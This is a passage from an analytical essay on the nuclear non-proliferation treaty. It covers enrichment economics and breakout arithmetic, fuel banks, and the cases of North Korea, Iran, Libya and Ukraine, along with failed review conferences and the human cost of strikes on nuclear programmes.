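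Seoul now wants the same right to enrich uranium as Saudi Arabia, according to Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite*. The Emirates, the only country in the region to have accepted the gold standard, could probably use the clause in their own agreement to ask for better terms. If they do, perhaps no other country in the region will accept it.

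### Why a small fuel plant rarely pays

Newcomers usually defend enrichment as a way to supply their own reactors. A reactor that produces 1 gigawatt of electricity uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, enriched to about 4.5%. The industry measures the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. To find the number needed, first work out how much natural uranium, at 0.711%, goes in for each kilogram of fuel. If the plant leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in its waste, the answer is

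(4.5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) = 9.22 kg

so 8.22 kg comes out as waste. The standard formula then gives each stream a value per kilogram, *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)), where *x* is the fraction of uranium-235, and subtracts the value of what went in from the value of what came out:

1 × 2.78 + 8.22 × 5.96 − 9.22 × 4.87 ≈ 6.9 SWU per kilogram of fuel

Twenty tonnes therefore take about 137,000 SWU a year. At $200 each, a round figure close to mid-2020s market prices, they cost about $27 million. The reactor produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so enrichment costs roughly a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or about 4% of the total if the electricity costs 8 cents to produce.

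A country that builds its own plant can save only part of that 4%, and with one reactor it will probably save nothing. Large plants spread the cost of engineers, guards and spare parts over millions of SWU. The table compares two cases using assumed construction and running costs. The assumed construction cost is $2,000 per SWU of yearly capacity for a small plant and $1,000 for a larger one, with a tenth of it charged each year.

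| | One reactor | Ten reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment needed per year | 137,000 SWU | 1.37 million SWU |
| Cost of buying it | $27 million | $274 million |
| Yearly charge for building the plant | $27 million | $137 million |
| Yearly running costs | $20 million | $80 million |
| Cost of making it at home | $47 million | $217 million |

On these figures, a country with one reactor loses $20 million a year by enriching its own uranium, while a country with ten comes out ahead. South Korea has enough reactors to make a respectable economic case for enrichment. Saudi Arabia plans two, which is too few to make that case. But relying on the loss to deter a government would be risky, because $20 million adds only about a quarter of a cent to each kilowatt-hour, which an oil exporter can easily afford.

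The same arithmetic explains why the incumbents worry about even a small civil plant. Enriching natural uranium to 90% takes about 5,800 SWU for one significant quantity. If its operators rearranged the machines, a plant just big enough to supply a single reactor could make enough for about 24 bombs a year. Starting from reactor fuel would be even faster, because most of the enrichment work is already done.

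### Depending on a supplier

Besides cost, a government may want its own plant because buying all its fuel abroad means trusting its supplier, and the United States has given customers reasons not to. In 1974 it stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked, and it made some existing contracts conditional, including Brazil's. Brazil turned to West Germany the following year. After Congress tightened export law in 1978, Washington refused to keep fuelling India's Tarapur power station, which an American company had built, and France took over the supply.

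The United States now has the same worry. Its law will end imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028, and it has put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity to secure supplies. Since Washington describes foreign fuel as a danger, a newcomer can fairly ask why the danger is less for a smaller country.

A national enrichment plant is an expensive way to insure against a fuel cutoff, though. A year's finished fuel for one reactor costs about $80 million at recent prices, including the uranium. Borrowing at 5% to keep a spare year's supply in store would cost a government $4 million a year, so the $20 million that the small plant loses each year would cover a five-year stockpile. The plant also needs about 184 tonnes of natural uranium a year, which an embargo would probably cut off too unless the country had a mine. Saudi Arabia's known deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine, according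 to a 2022 report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, quoted by the Arms Control Association.

The IAEA set up a shared reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries that don't want to bear even this cost alone. It opened in October 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, and holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough for one large reactor's first load or more than four years of refuelling. Donors paid about $150 million for it, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The United States, the European Union, the Emirates, Kuwait and Norway gave most of the rest. Russia keeps a separate reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia.

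A country can draw on the fuel bank in Kazakhstan if political or other exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot buy fuel on the market. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, pay the market price and have no safeguards dispute before the IAEA's Board. It does not have to renounce enrichment. Even so, when the Board approved the bank in 2010, six members abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Many developing countries suspected that a guaranteed supply would become an argument for denying them enrichment plants of their own.

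By the mid-2020s nobody had used the bank. That may mean that the market works well, as the bank's founders hoped, and a reserve can be useful even if nobody draws on it. But the bank offers only narrow protection. A government accused of breaking its safeguards agreement is among the most likely to lose its supplier, and the bank would turn it away. The bank's uranium is also only the raw material for fuel. Each reactor design needs its own fuel assemblies, which few companies make, and qualifying a new supplier can take years.

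### Does civil help lead to weapons?

Suppliers justify their refusals by saying that civil help can be used to make bombs. The standard example is the Canadian research reactor that produced the plutonium for India's first test, and the reactor that Washington made Taiwan shut down was of the same Canadian type. Research reactors and training courses also teach people to handle radioactive material, a skill that weapons programmes need.

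In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that had received civil help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they later faced military disputes. Even help that had no military purpose at the start lowers the expected cost of a bomb, and a government is tempted to build one when it feels threatened.

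Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) drew a narrower conclusion. It found that countries were much more likely to build nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", meaning help with weapon design, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Two of the clearest examples are France's help with a reprocessing plant in Israel and China's help to Pakistan. Kroenig argues that ordinary civil help matters far less. If he is right, suppliers have been drawing the line between civil and sensitive help in about the right place.

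Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries that received IAEA technical cooperation related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for an agency that both promotes and polices nuclear technology, but it is not evidence against the whole programme, which also supports hospitals and insect control.

Self-selection is a problem for all three studies, as it is for studies of the treaty. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors, training and fuel-cycle projects, so recipients may have been more dangerous before the help arrived. Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. A cooperation agreement might also cover anything from an exchange of scientists to a power station.

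Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek weapons, which also counts against the broad version of the claim. His finding can be reconciled with Fuhrmann's, because a power station gives a country a head start towards a weapon but also something to lose if its fuel supplier objects. Reactors that depend on imported fuel may therefore be fairly safe to share, while an enrichment plant takes away much of the supplier's leverage.

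The IAEA has reason to be careful with fuel-cycle projects whichever way the causation runs. If the projects tempt governments that weren't seeking a bomb, the agency should offer fewer of them. If governments that already want a bomb ask for the projects, the agency should treat their requests as a warning and examine them more closely before agreeing.

Saudi Arabia would be a harder test than most of the cases in these studies, because its leaders have already said under what circumstances they would want a bomb. According to press reports, the American answer is a "black box" enrichment plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil without letting Saudi staff see the centrifuges. The United States has never built and run such a plant in a country without nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association points out that the kingdom could seize the Saudi one if relations broke down.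 Information could also leak, as Urenco's centrifuge designs did through Khan.

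## How stable has the cap been?

The obvious measure of the cap's stability is the number of nuclear powers, which is very reassuring. It also matters how many countries have stopped just short of a weapon, and whether governments still renew and enforce the rules. If Americans build an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, for example, the kingdom will move closer to a bomb without breaking any rule or adding to the number of nuclear powers. The other two measures are less reassuring, mainly because of Iran and because the incumbents no longer agree with one another.

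Six countries built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the treaty took effect, counting Israel, which probably had a bomb by 1967. Four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The pace fell from about one every four years to one every fourteen. South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Of the four, only North Korea had joined the treaty before building weapons.

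### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. It did not accept inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The inspectors asked to see two waste sites that might settle the matter, and the government refused.

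On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice under Article X that it would leave the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. A 1994 deal to freeze its plutonium production then kept it in the treaty for eight years. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993.

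Many governments replied that North Korea had to give three months' notice again, but nobody could make it do so. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February, but the Council could not agree even on a statement because China and Russia objected. The chairman of that year's treaty meeting avoided the legal question by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, when it also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. North Korea has tested five more devices since then and has several dozen warheads.

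The episode showed that a member can obtain reactors and training under the treaty, break its safeguards agreement and then leave. It also showed that the consequences depend on whether the five permanent members of the Security Council agree. In 2005 European governments proposed that the Council meet whenever a country gave notice of withdrawal, and that a departing country lose the use of nuclear equipment it had imported as a member. The treaty's members did not adopt these proposals, but in 2009 the Council affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to write into their contracts a right to demand the return of what they had supplied.

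No country has left the treaty since North Korea in 2003. That is some evidence that leaving is unattractive, though North Korea was already so isolated that we can learn little from its experience about what a trading country would suffer.

### How close Iran came

A country's latent ability to build nuclear weapons is harder to measure than its arsenal. Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all have enrichment plants and no bomb, and the Dutch program worries few people. Iran has worried other governments far more because it hid its plants and enriched uranium well beyond what its reactors needed.

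In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then found that Iran had secretly imported uranium and enriched small amounts of it, both of which it should have reported. In September 2009 American, British and French leaders exposed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had also run a coordinated programme of work relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003.

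The deal that Iran reached in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China limited its latency but did not eliminate it. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep about 200 kg of that uranium and run 5,060 of its older centrifuges. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The limits aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Each of the older centrifuges does about 0.9 SWU of enrichment work a year, so all 5,060 could do about 4,550 SWU. Producing one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb, takes about 5,800 SWU starting from natural uranium, and the permitted stock would have saved Iran about 1,000. The remaining 4,800 SWU would have taken slightly more than a year.

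President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran kept to them for another year and then broke them one after another. It began enriching to 60% in April 2021. Producing a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from 60% material takes only about 86 more SWU (assuming that the plant leaves 5% uranium-235 in its waste), so Iran had already done more than 98% of the enrichment work for that material. A few hundred modern centrifuges could do the rest in weeks.

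Iran would still have had to build the weapon itself, and American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that they did not think it was doing so. But Iran is the only non-nuclear member of the treaty to have enriched uranium to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and nobody has offered a convincing civil use for 440 kg of it.

Countries can also use latency to bargain. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a country has the most bargaining power when it has enough fuel technology to make a bomb plausible, but not so much that others stop believing it would hold back. Iran was probably near that point in 2015 and well past it in 2025.

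### Inspectors in Iran after the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out how inspections would resume, but Iran ended it on 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution criticizing it.

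By February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked for access, but Iran replied that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped the remaining inspection work.

In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, in early June and again in September, and none of Iran's other 19 declared nuclear facilities. Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without telling the agency exactly where it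 is. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, pressed this point with the Board on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

The IAEA reported on 13 November that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency does not know whether Iran has diverted any of it. Its last estimate of the stockpile dates from 13 June 2025, although it aims to check highly enriched uranium every month. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived the bombing, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

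Neither side had changed its position by the end of November. At the Board's meeting on the 19th, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

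Iran was still a member of the treaty at that point. Legislators had introduced a withdrawal bill on 28 March, citing Article X, and another after the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). The leaders may see little to gain by leaving, since as a member Iran can claim a right to enrich and complain that nuclear powers bombed inspected plants, even while keeping the inspectors out.

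Disputes of this kind can end. Syria refused for years to explain the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and its policy changed only when the Assad government fell. It is now working with the agency to settle questions that have been open for fifteen years, according to a statement to the same September meeting (Farrey 2026, *Syria*).

### Why a country might refuse to stop

In 2026 Iran still refused to give up its uranium after two wars, a naval blockade and renewed United Nations sanctions. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, thinks that strengthening threats, as governments often do in response to such defiance, can make matters worse. He cites estimates that American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. He argues that the strength of a threat is only half of what matters, because the target must also believe that it will escape punishment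 if it gives in. In what he calls the assurance dilemma, the steps a government takes to make its threat believable also make its promise of restraint less believable.

A few symbols show how this works. Let *s* be the harm the punishment would do and *g* what the target gains by keeping its programme. Let *p* be the chance of punishment if it refuses to stop, and *q* the chance of punishment if it stops. Refusing is worth *g* − *ps* and stopping is worth −*qs*, so the target stops only if

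(*p* − *q*)*s* > *g*

If *s* is 10 and *g* is 3, both invented values, then with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.1 the left side is 5 and the target stops. If the coercer then moves bombers into range and its politicians talk of overthrowing the target's government, the threat becomes more believable and *p* rises to 0.9. But the target also suspects that it will be attacked whatever it does, so *q* rises to 0.7. The left side falls to 2, and the target carries on.

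Pauly identifies several reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies, and Iran has had cause to worry about all of them. First, the coercer may have other demands. Washington also objects to Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supports, so sanctions could remain after a nuclear concession. Second, there may be more than one coercer. An American president's promise does not bind Israel or, as Iran learned in 2018, the next president. Finally, a concession can reveal information that invites more threats. Iran's mission in Vienna said in November that attackers could use what inspectors learned to choose targets, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran. A coercer can reduce these fears by tying a particular punishment to a particular demand, by showing that it controls its allies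 and its own legislature, and by telling the target what the coercer already knows.

The timing of the attacks can't have helped, since the bombing began two days after Grossi attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the parliamentary committee, said that the treaty had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor stopped repeated strikes on Iran's plants, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*.

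The Jewish Press replies that Iran stockpiled the uranium that provoked the attacks, that its duty to admit inspectors comes from the treaty rather than the abandoned deal, and that openness is the best protection against attack. The legal point is right, but the advice about openness is harder to accept because the June 2025 attacks hit plants that inspectors had been visiting. Still, a government determined to build a bomb would also complain of broken promises, and outsiders can't easily tell it from a frightened one.

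### What happened to Libya

Libya is the best example of a government that gave up its programme under pressure and then fell to the countries that had pressured it. Muammar Gaddafi's officials had been talking secretly with Britain and the United States for about nine months when he renounced his weapons in December 2003. In those talks Libya wanted assurance that Washington was not seeking to overthrow him. By then the two governments had the centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, so Gaddafi would reveal little by confessing, and Pauly thinks this sort of situation makes a concession easier. American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment in January 2004. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

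In March 2011, after Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising and advanced on Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO bombed his forces for seven months, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 bargain had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar lesson that month.

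The Western governments had not lied to Gaddafi in 2003, as far as anyone knows, and they did not intervene in 2011 over nuclear weapons. Libya was also years from a bomb, with many of its centrifuges still in their crates, so keeping the programme might not have saved him. But a leader deciding whether to disarm cares about whether he will survive, whatever the reason for an attack. North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2011, so Gaddafi's fall cannot explain its decision to build them. His fall has probably made it harder to persuade North Korea to give them up.

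### What Ukraine gave up

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, on long-range missiles and at bomber bases, and a few thousand smaller ones that Russia had removed by May 1992. On paper this was the third-largest arsenal in the world. Ukraine agreed to send the strategic warheads to Russia, and the last of them left in 1996.

Ukraine received reactor fuel made from uranium in the warheads, American money for dismantling missiles, and a political promise. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The Americans had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The signatories had to consult one another if someone broke the promise, but they had to go to the Security Council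 only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion.

Many Ukrainians now regard the 1994 decision to give up nuclear weapons as a mistake. Critics of that view say Ukraine never had a usable deterrent. Ukrainian crews looked after the missiles, but the launch codes were in Moscow. Russian laboratories did the regular servicing the warheads needed, and Ukraine had no plant to make replacements.

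Others answer that physical possession mattered a good deal. Ukraine had a large missile factory in Dnipropetrovsk and a firm in Kharkiv that made guidance systems. Its engineers could perhaps have replaced the controls in a year or two, or reused the material in the warheads. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the fullest history of these negotiations, shows that Kyiv claimed to own the warheads but not to be able to fire them. The treaty had no category for such a country. Ukraine could join only as a non-nuclear member, and staying out would have meant isolation while its economy was collapsing.

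The two accounts are compatible. Ukraine gave up latency, meaning a good chance of having a bomb a few years later, and it might have faced a Russian attack while it tried to build one. No one can know whether it would have reached a working arsenal, or whether one would have kept Russia out. Its case still damages the cap, because Russia, one of the treaty's guardians, attacked a newcomer that had kept its side of the agreement.

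### Allies who are thinking about a bomb

Polls regularly find that about seven in ten South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build them if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later he and President Biden announced a joint group to discuss American nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the treaty. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, also reaffirmed it in Washington in August 2025. Support for a South Korean bomb is much lower among officials, scholars and businesspeople, at about a third in a survey that CSIS published in 2024. Some conservative politicians now argue instead for latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly. The enrichment rights that Seoul is seeking would provide some of it, whatever the government's motive.

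European governments have mostly discussed relying on an ally's nuclear weapons rather than building their own. In March 2025, with President Trump casting doubt on American protection, President Macron offered to discuss how French weapons might protect France's allies. Two days later the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at "opportunities related to nuclear weapons". The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in February 2026 that he was holding confidential talks with Macron on the subject, and that Germany would respect its legal obligations, which include its second renunciation of nuclear weapons, in the reunification treaty of 1990. In March 2026, Macron ordered a larger arsenal and said that French nuclear-armed aircraft could at times deploy to allied countries.

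None of these governments has proposed leaving the treaty or is known to have started a weapons programme. But the threat to withdraw American protection, which stopped Seoul in the 1970s, is losing some of its force. In Pauly's terms, such a threat works only if the ally will keep its protection by obeying. If South Koreans or Poles come to think the Americans may leave anyway, *q* rises towards *p* and Washington has less to threaten them with.

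### Three failed conferences

The members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. In 2015 the United States, with British and Canadian support, blocked the document over a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops had occupied.

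In 2026 the members could not agree on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have put the text forward and made one of the two countries block it in public. He decided not to, and afterwards called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

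In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that each of these conferences deadlocked over a single regional dispute, and that the members should stop centring their meetings on such disputes. That would remove the immediate obstacle, but there were others. Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons, and Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural agreement on how to improve the reviews, according to Chatham House. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026), who was in the hall, writes that the conference president cut so much from the text to keep the nuclear powers on board, including the whole North Korean passage, that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared whether it passed.

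Opinions differ on how much the failed review conferences matter. Some see little cause for concern because the treaty is permanent, inspectors can work without a final document, and only four of the eleven conferences have agreed on a full one. The failure in 2005 also did not stop the members from agreeing in 2010. Elbahtimy calls this reasoning "self-soothing", because a treaty depends on its members' continued willingness to invest in it, and there had never been three failures in a row before.

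Votes on enforcement are probably better evidence than final documents, because they show what governments will do when a member breaks the rules. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in favour. It did so again in September 2026 with 23 votes in favour, but Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. In March 2024, when it was firing North Korean shells at Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

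## What the cap cost the people who lived under it

When the Security Council's permanent members could not agree on how to enforce the cap, individual governments used economic sanctions, sabotage or bombs. They rarely conquered a country, but thousands of people can die even when their government survives.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Israel and the United States, separately or together, have carried out the main attacks since the treaty took effect, apart from raids during the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War.

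| Date | Attack | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor | 10 Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian |
| September 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroy a reactor Syria was building at al-Kibar | No reliable count |
| 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm damages centrifuges at Natanz in Iran | None known |
| June 2025 | Israel, later joined by the United States, bombs Iran | About 1,100 in Iran and 31 in Israel, by each government's count |
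| From February 2026 | The United States and Israel bomb Iran again | At least 3,500 in Iran |

Stuxnet, the least bloody of the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings, and it probably ruined about 1,000 machines. The United States and Israel are the suspected governments, and neither has admitted responsibility. Between 2010 and 2020, attackers killed five Iranian scientists linked to nuclear work, and most observers blame Israel. A Georgia Tech study found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes.

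*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) collects the known attacks on nuclear plants since 1941, along with those that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. It identifies only two peacetime strikes, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen attacks, including wartime raids, on countries without the bomb.

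Fuhrmann also describes at least seven cases in which one country seriously considered attacking another's nuclear programme and held back. Kennedy's officials discussed using small nuclear weapons against Chinese plants. The Soviet Union asked Washington to help it strike South Africa. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks that raid could well have started a war between India and Pakistan, so the low death toll before 2025 was partly luck.

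It is less clear what held these governments back. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) finds little statistical evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. It concludes that governments attack when they expect the other side to use a bomb or behave aggressively once it has one. But Fuhrmann also writes that the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials worried about condemnation.

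In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. That was no longer true by June 2025, because the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes twice in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that bombing would work against a programme spread over many sites, some perhaps unknown. That forecast has held up better, since most of Iran's highly enriched uranium seems to have survived two rounds of bombing.

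### The conquest of Iraq

The United States and Britain conquered Iraq in 2003, and their main stated purpose was to disarm it. They invaded on 20 March, took Baghdad three weeks later and ran the country until June 2004.

The legal argument for invading Iraq in 2003 also rested on disarmament. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The British attorney general advised that Iraq's failure to comply had revived the Council's original permission to use force. Two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

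Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles deaths from press and official reports, has documented about 200,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion. Coalition troops killed some of these people, but insurgents, militias and unidentified attackers killed most of them, in a civil conflict that the invasion made possible.

Defenders of the treaty can fairly say that it was not responsible for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Security Council never approved the invasion, and France, Russia and China, three of the five recognised nuclear powers, opposed it. But the cap has always relied on national power as well as inspectors, and in this case the United States, its most powerful enforcer, did not believe the inspectors.

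Enforcers are likely to make mistakes of this kind again. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a country that monitors another's nuclear work imperfectly and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent, and some of the resulting wars are "mistaken". An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the monitoring country gains 10 from preventing an imminent bomb and loses 3 from fighting a war. It benefits on average from attacking whenever it thinks the chance of an imminent bomb is above 30%. If its estimates are accurate, seven in ten of the wars it starts at that threshold will be against countries that were not about to get a bomb.

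The 3 for the watcher's losses in a war also leaves out the losses of people in the target country. If the watcher counted those losses as 6, the total would be 9, and it would attack only if it were at least 90% sure.

### The wars in Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 came close to an attempt at conquest. President Trump's stated military aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, eliminate its navy and keep it from getting nuclear weapons, according to Business Standard's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026). He also cited the chance that Iranians might overthrow their government. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the government was still broadly intact six months later, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 182*. Iran remained unconquered largely because its government survived.

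The most careful count of the dead comes from HRANA, a US-based Iranian rights group. By 7 April, the day of the first ceasefire, it had documented 3,636 deaths in Iran (ARY News, *Iran reports 3,468 dead in war with US, Israel*, 2026). They included 1,701 civilians (at least 254 of them children), 1,221 military personnel and 714 people it could not classify. Iran's official figure that month was 3,468, and the judiciary gave 3,519 in June (Anadolu Agency, *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı*, 2026). Journalists could not check either count on the ground, so it is reassuring that the government and a group hostile to it agreed to within about 5%.

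In November an Iranian official put the combined toll of the 2025 and 2026 wars much higher, at nearly 7,200 dead, according to the state outlet Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026). The government had put the 2025 toll at about 1,100, which would leave some 6,100 for 2026, about 2,600 more than the earlier count. The fighting after June seems too light to account for the difference, so the official's figure should be treated as a claim.

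On the first day of the 2026 war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they reasoned that American forces had intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, did not verify it adequately, and fired despite knowing that they might hit a civilian building. Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but the investigators did not allege that anyone had. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry.

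By late August, more than 3.2 million people had left their homes for other parts of Iran, according to UN refugee agency figures in Diario Libre's *Seis meses de la guerra de Irán en cifras* (2026). In Lebanon, where Israel fought Iran's ally Hezbollah, more than 4,300 people had died. Oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz were 77% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than before the war. The price of a barrel rose from about $72 to nearly $120 in March, and people in countries that had never broken a nuclear rule also paid the higher price.

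The American blockade of Iranian ports has hurt people who had no part in the nuclear programme. According to Hürriyet's *İranlılar karanlığa mahkûm*, Iran already had an energy shortage when attacks damaged four gas-processing plants and put 4,200 megawatts of generating capacity out of use. The national electricity company announced two-hour power cuts every second day from 1 December 2026. An Iranian legislator said 600,000 people had lost their jobs in six months because of power shortages.

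Iran's government has also killed its own people, probably in larger numbers than the bombing has. HRANA puts the death toll from the crackdown on protests in December 2025 and January 2026 at more than 7,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (2026). American defenders of the war cite these killings, which are a good reason to want the government gone, but a war that leaves it in power does little for its victims.

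The earlier bombing may have made repression worse. After the June 2025 attacks, the authorities arrested thousands of people, including lawyers and journalists, and widened the death penalty for spying, according to UN News' *Iran* (2025). Executions that year reached their highest recorded level since 2015. Israel's June 2025 strikes also hit Tehran's Evin prison, which held many human rights defenders. About 80 people died there, including prisoners and visiting relatives.

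### Sanctions and Iraqi children

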